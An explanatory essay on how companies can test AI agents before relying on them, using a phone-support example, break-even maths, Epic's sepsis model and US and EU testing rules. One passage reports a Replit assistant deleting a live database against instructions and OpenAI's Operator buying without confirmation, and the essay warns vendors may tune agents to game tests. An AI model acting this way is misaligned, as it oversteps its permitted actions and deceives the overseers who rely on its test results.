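Journalists are more likely to report failures than successes. Suppose 1,000 companies buy an AI agent after an impressive demonstration, and it disappoints 100 of them. If journalists write about 20% of the disappointments and 1% of the successes, the public will read about 20 failures and 9 successes. A reader who counted the stories would estimate a failure rate of 69%, when the actual rate is 10%.

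Failures can also go unreported. Vendors publish success stories, and a private company that wastes $5 million on an agent has good reason not to disclose it. MD Anderson and New York City are public institutions, and much of what the public knows about their projects comes from published audits. A private hospital could have spent the same $62 million without leaving any public record. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than the news suggests.

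Nearly every vendor gives a demonstration before a sale, so nearly every project begins with one, whether it fails or succeeds. Even a complete list of failures therefore would not show how often demonstrations mislead people. If 98% of failures and 98% of successes began with a good demonstration, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the fact that a failed project began with one is no evidence about why it failed.

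To find out, researchers would have to recruit companies before anyone knew the results, record what each had seen and how well it expected the system to work, and then follow all of them, including those that decided not to buy.

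## Testing a system before relying on it

A company can apply the same idea to a single system without waiting for that research. In an acceptance test, the buyer chooses the test cases and sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result, counts every failure, and relies on the system only if it passes.

Suppose the vendor of the customer-support agent offers a version that answers phone calls. The company takes 10,000 calls a month. Each call the agent handles correctly saves the company $1, and each call it gets wrong costs $9.

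### The break-even success rate

An error costs nine times what a success saves, as in the earlier example of an agent acting without review, so the agent again has to succeed 90% of the time to break even. In general:

break-even success rate = cost of an error / (cost of an error + saving from a success)

The company tests the agent on 300 calls, and it fails 12, or 4%. Another 300 calls would probably give a slightly different figure, so the company calculates a 95% interval, the range of true failure rates that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives 2.3% to 6.9%. The whole range is below 10%, so the agent is worth using.

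Now suppose a wrong call costs $49, perhaps because angry callers switch to a competitor. The break-even success rate rises to 98%, which means the agent can fail on at most 2% of calls. The whole interval is above that limit, so the company should reject the agent.

| True failure rate | Gain per call if an error costs $9 | Gain per call if an error costs $49 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | $0.77 | −$0.15 |
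| 4% | $0.60 | −$1.00 |
| 6.9% | $0.31 | −$2.45 |

At 10,000 calls a month, the best estimate is a gain of $6,000 in one case and a loss of $10,000 in the other. A board that asks only about the agent's accuracy can't tell which case it is approving.

### From a few chosen calls to 300 sampled ones

Six steps turn a demonstration into evidence that can support this calculation.

| Step | Distortion it removes | What it costs |
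|---|---|---|
| Let the buyer choose the inputs | The vendor picks requests that the agent handles well | An hour or two of an employee's time |
| Sample cases at random from real records | Buyers pick memorable cases over typical ones | Privacy clearance and time to write down the right answers |
| Repeat the runs | A lucky run looks like a dependable result | Computing fees and more marking |
| Fix the pass mark in advance | People redefine success after seeing the score | An argument about money before the test |
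| Run the system silently beside current practice | Tidy data and special setups hide problems | Weeks of paying for both the agent and the staff |
| Widen use in stages, with a rule for stopping | A good test leads straight to a full rollout | Slower savings and two processes to manage |

An employee who chooses the test calls will probably pick memorable ones, such as the angriest caller of the year, which are no more typical than the examples a vendor prefers. Drawing 300 calls at random from the past year's records avoids both problems. If an experienced employee needs ten minutes per call to write down the right answer and grade the AI agent's, the job takes 50 hours and costs $1,500 at $30 an hour.

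Repeating the runs shows whether the agent fails the same calls every time or different ones. If it always fails the same calls, the company could send those to people. Repeating the runs does not make the sample larger, though, because five runs of 300 calls still cover only 300 customers' problems.

Rabanser and colleagues also recommend varying the test conditions, as they did in their own study. They recommend repeating the test later because an agent's performance can decline unnoticed as the systems around it change.

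### Setting the pass mark

If an error costs $9 and the company tests 300 calls, the top of the 95% interval stays below 10% as long as the agent fails no more than 19 of them. The company can write down that 19-failure limit before the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 10% would pass only 1.7% of the time, while one with a true rate of 4% would pass about 98% of the time.

This protection depends on testing each version once. If the vendor could try again on ten fresh samples without improving the agent, the 10% agent would have a 16% chance of passing at least once.

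A stricter requirement needs a bigger test. If an error costs $49, the agent can fail at most one call in a 300-call test for the top of the confidence interval to stay below 2%. But an agent that really fails 1% of calls would earn the company $0.50 a call, and it would not pass this test about 80% of the time. It would pass a 1,500-call test about 88% of the time, but marking that test would cost $7,500.

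The company also has to decide before the test what counts as a failure. New York City and its auditors reported different accuracy figures for the same chatbot partly because they counted different sets of questions. The sponsor and the finance department could easily disagree about whether a call is a failure if the agent gives the right answer but takes 20 minutes.

### Running silently beside the staff

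In a silent run, the agent receives information from live calls and records what it would do, but nobody sees or acts on its answers. The agent has to work with the real customer database, including its duplicates. Automation bias can't affect the employees' decisions, so they provide an independent comparison.

A silent run can also show how often employees are wrong, which the break-even calculation left out. The $9 cost of a wrong call is $10 of damage minus the $1 the company saves by not having an employee take the call. If employees get 3% of calls wrong, the company is already paying for those errors, so the agent could fail 13% of calls and still break even.

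If each error costs $49, allowing for the employees' mistakes raises the acceptable failure rate from 2% to 5%. That is inside the interval of 2.3% to 6.9%, so the test result is no longer enough to reject the agent. The company would need to test more calls to decide.

Running an agent silently tests its decisions better than its conversations. The agent can propose a refund, but callers can't hear it, so it can't ask them questions. The company won't learn how the agent copes with someone who interrupts or misunderstands until it starts talking to customers.

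### Widening use in stages

The agent might take 5% of calls at first, then 25%, then all of them. At each stage, employees could carefully check 200 randomly chosen calls, and the company could pause the rollout if the agent had mishandled 15 or more. This rule would trigger a pause less than 2% of the time if the agent still mishandled 4% of calls, and about 90% of the time if it now mishandled 10%.

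Checking 200 calls carefully gives a better estimate of the error rate than glancing at all of them, because hurried reviewers miss many errors. A separate rule could pause the agent immediately after any single error above $1,000. Someone other than the project's sponsor should apply both rules.

The stopping rule is useful only if the company keeps enough phone staff to take the calls when the agent has to stop.

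### What 300 calls miss

Suppose that once in 5,000 calls, the agent sends $20,000 to the wrong person. Such errors would cost an average of $4 per call, far more than the $0.60 the agent otherwise earns. A test of 300 calls would have only a 6% chance of including such an error, so the agent would probably pass and then lose the company about $34,000 a month.

Testing enough calls to measure such a rare error would be very expensive. Limiting what the agent can do is cheaper. If the agent can't refund more than $200 without an employee's approval, the same error costs an average of $0.04 per call.

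Rabanser and colleagues describe real cases in which AI systems that had seemed capable in internal assessments failed in use. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

The test can also become outdated when customers start calling about different things. Suppose 240 of the 300 sampled calls were about parcels and the agent failed three of them, while the other 60 were about returns and it failed nine. After Christmas, returns rise from 20% of calls to 70%. Although the agent hasn't changed, its overall failure rate rises from 4% to 10.9%, and it starts losing money.

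Breaking the result down by type of call would have warned the company. The breakdown also suggests that people should handle returns instead of the agent, which would raise the monthly gain from $6,000 to about $7,000. With only 60 return calls, however, the true failure rate on returns could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%, so the company should test more of them before deciding.

### Epic's sepsis model

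A case from American hospitals shows why buyers should test a system on their own records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, a test by outsiders on patients the developer did not use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) says that this study and several later ones found that the model distinguished poorly between patients with and without sepsis, and that its scores did not match the real risk.

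They suggest that the model may have performed worse than expected partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor may learn nothing new from an alert based on that order. Epic had also compared the model's predictions with nonclinical labels, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

The usual measure of such a model is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of Epic's first model found values from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that bought the model because it worked well elsewhere could have received predictions no better than chance.

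Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, addresses the earlier criticisms and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it.

| | First model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ranking a sepsis patient higher | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
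| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis, when catching 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised model did better at every site, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had used Emory's score as its alert threshold, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases there. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours.

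These results leave out some patients the model can't help. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The hospitals ran only the old model silently, letting it score patients in the background after the new one took over the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both silently, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. The new model's alerts may therefore have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, so the effect was probably not large.

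In August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the first model, and 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the revised one. The study did not measure whether either model saved lives.

### More autonomy, stricter requirements

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. The break-even formula gives a rough idea of how steeply they should rise. In the table, the saving stays at $1 per correct call and only the cost of an error changes.

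| What the phone agent does | Cost of an error | Break-even success rate | Is 12 failures in 300 good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests answers to an employee on the call | $1 | 50% | Yes |
| Answers callers alone | $9 | 90% | Yes |
| Answers alone and issues refunds | $49 | 98% | No |
| Answers alone and can close accounts | $999 | 99.9% | No |

The first row assumes that the employee notices bad suggestions, and a company should measure whether that happens. Using the same saving throughout is also generous, since the company still pays the employee.

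The researchers suggest that an organization set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot into regular use, much as aircraft systems must be certified before they fly. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have an excellent average. The phone agent should have a separate pass mark for severe errors.

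They also warn that vendors can game these metrics and that organizations could use a good score to justify launching too early. In their view, a good score is necessary before an agent launches, but not sufficient.

### Testing rules in the United States

Law or government policy requires some organizations to test AI systems. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued rules for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The intelligence agencies are exempt.

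Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It must also write an impact assessment, have someone who did not help develop the system review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. An agency without access to the model can query the system and observe the answers, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. If it sends test data, it would be wise to withhold the correct answers.

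OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. These exceptions reduce the burden of testing, but the pilot exemption could cover a lot of AI. Agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The technology news site FedScoop reports that most listed uses were still pilots or had not yet launched.

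Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. When FedScoop contacted 28 agencies, some had met the requirements, others had reclassified their systems or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline.

Reclassifying a system can remove the duty to test it. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact, even when the AI helps to evaluate applicants. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the AI is not the principal basis for the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that the advice was for "overly cautious" agencies (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

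Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without making the decision, in which case the safeguards won't apply. The experiments on automation bias support this concern. OPM's reasoning holds only if officials review each applicant independently, and measuring how well they do so would require a test.

### The delay in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires companies to test high-risk systems before selling them, against measures and thresholds defined in advance. This requirement does not apply yet.

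In May 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable that its research service updated in October 2026.

The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay only gave the EU more time and left the law's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

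The phone agent would probably fall outside both sets of rules, since a retailer is not a federal agency and routine customer service is not on the EU's high-risk list. The retailer's directors have to decide for themselves how much testing is worth paying for.

### The price of delay

Testing can cost more than it saves. Suppose a wrong call costs $9 and the directors think the agent is equally likely to fail on 4% or 20% of calls. At 4%, the agent earns $6,000 a month, and at 20%, it loses $10,000. Checking 300 calls costs $1,500 and reliably shows which failure rate is correct.

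| Plan | Average result over one year |
|---|---|
| Launch now and never measure errors | −$24,000 |
| Launch now, check 300 live calls and stop after a month if the agent is bad | $29,500 |
| Test for one month, then launch only if the agent is good | $31,500 |
| Test for three months, then launch only if the agent is good | $25,500 |

Measuring the errors is worth more than $50,000, but it hardly matters whether the company does so just before or just after the launch. A three-month test is worse than learning from live calls. If the directors had good reason to think there was an 80% chance of having the better agent, launching now with checks would be worth $2,800 more than even the one-month test.

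If an error instead costs $49, even the better agent loses money, so a month of learning from live calls would cost an average of $50,000. The company could find this out beforehand for $1,500.

Organizations that test heavily also struggle to keep up with new models. Epic released its revised sepsis model in 2022, and Wong and colleagues published their validation in February 2026. Language models change much faster. Epoch AI tested one version of Claude Fable in October 2026 and its successor in November. An organization that runs a six-month acceptance test could easily approve a model that the vendor has already replaced.

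Short tests are useful because a company can repeat them. Once employees have written down the right answers to 300 calls, the company can run the same calls on each new version of the agent and grade only the answers that changed. It should add new calls regularly and keep the set from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the agent to pass.

### When thin evidence is enough

A company can reasonably start using an AI system after little more than a demonstration if its errors do little harm and people notice them quickly and can undo them. An employee who asks AI to summarize a meeting they attended will spot most mistakes and lose a few minutes at worst. A formal test of 300 summaries would take more time than it saved.

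A company needs strong evidence that an AI system works when its errors are hard to notice, even if each one is small. An AI phone agent, for example, could overcharge callers by $2 for months without anyone complaining. The company also needs strong evidence before it does something irreversible because of the system, such as closing its call center. How thoroughly it tests should then depend on the cost of the layoffs rather than the price of the software.

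### Which steps have measured benefits

The case for random sampling is mathematical, because the margin of error follows from how the company draws the sample. In studies of local validation and repeated runs, Wong and colleagues found large differences between hospitals using the same product, and Rabanser and colleagues found agents that solved a task in one run and failed it in the next. Neither study measured whether organizations that run such tests make better decisions.

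Experiments have tested how a few measures affect decisions. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, presenting an AI as a black box, without a name or human manner, made participants less likely to give it every task. People also adjusted their trust sensibly when they learned whether an automated aid had been right, which supports checking a sample of live calls and telling staff the results. Reference class forecasting is supported by data from thousands of past projects, but it corrects the budget rather than the estimated success rate.

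The arguments for fixing the pass mark in advance, running the system silently and widening its use in stages rest mostly on logic. Each step removes a known source of error, but that doesn't show how much money it saves or how many failures it prevents. A company that can afford only one step should probably check a random sample of its own calls, which in this example costs $1,500 and can reverse the decision.
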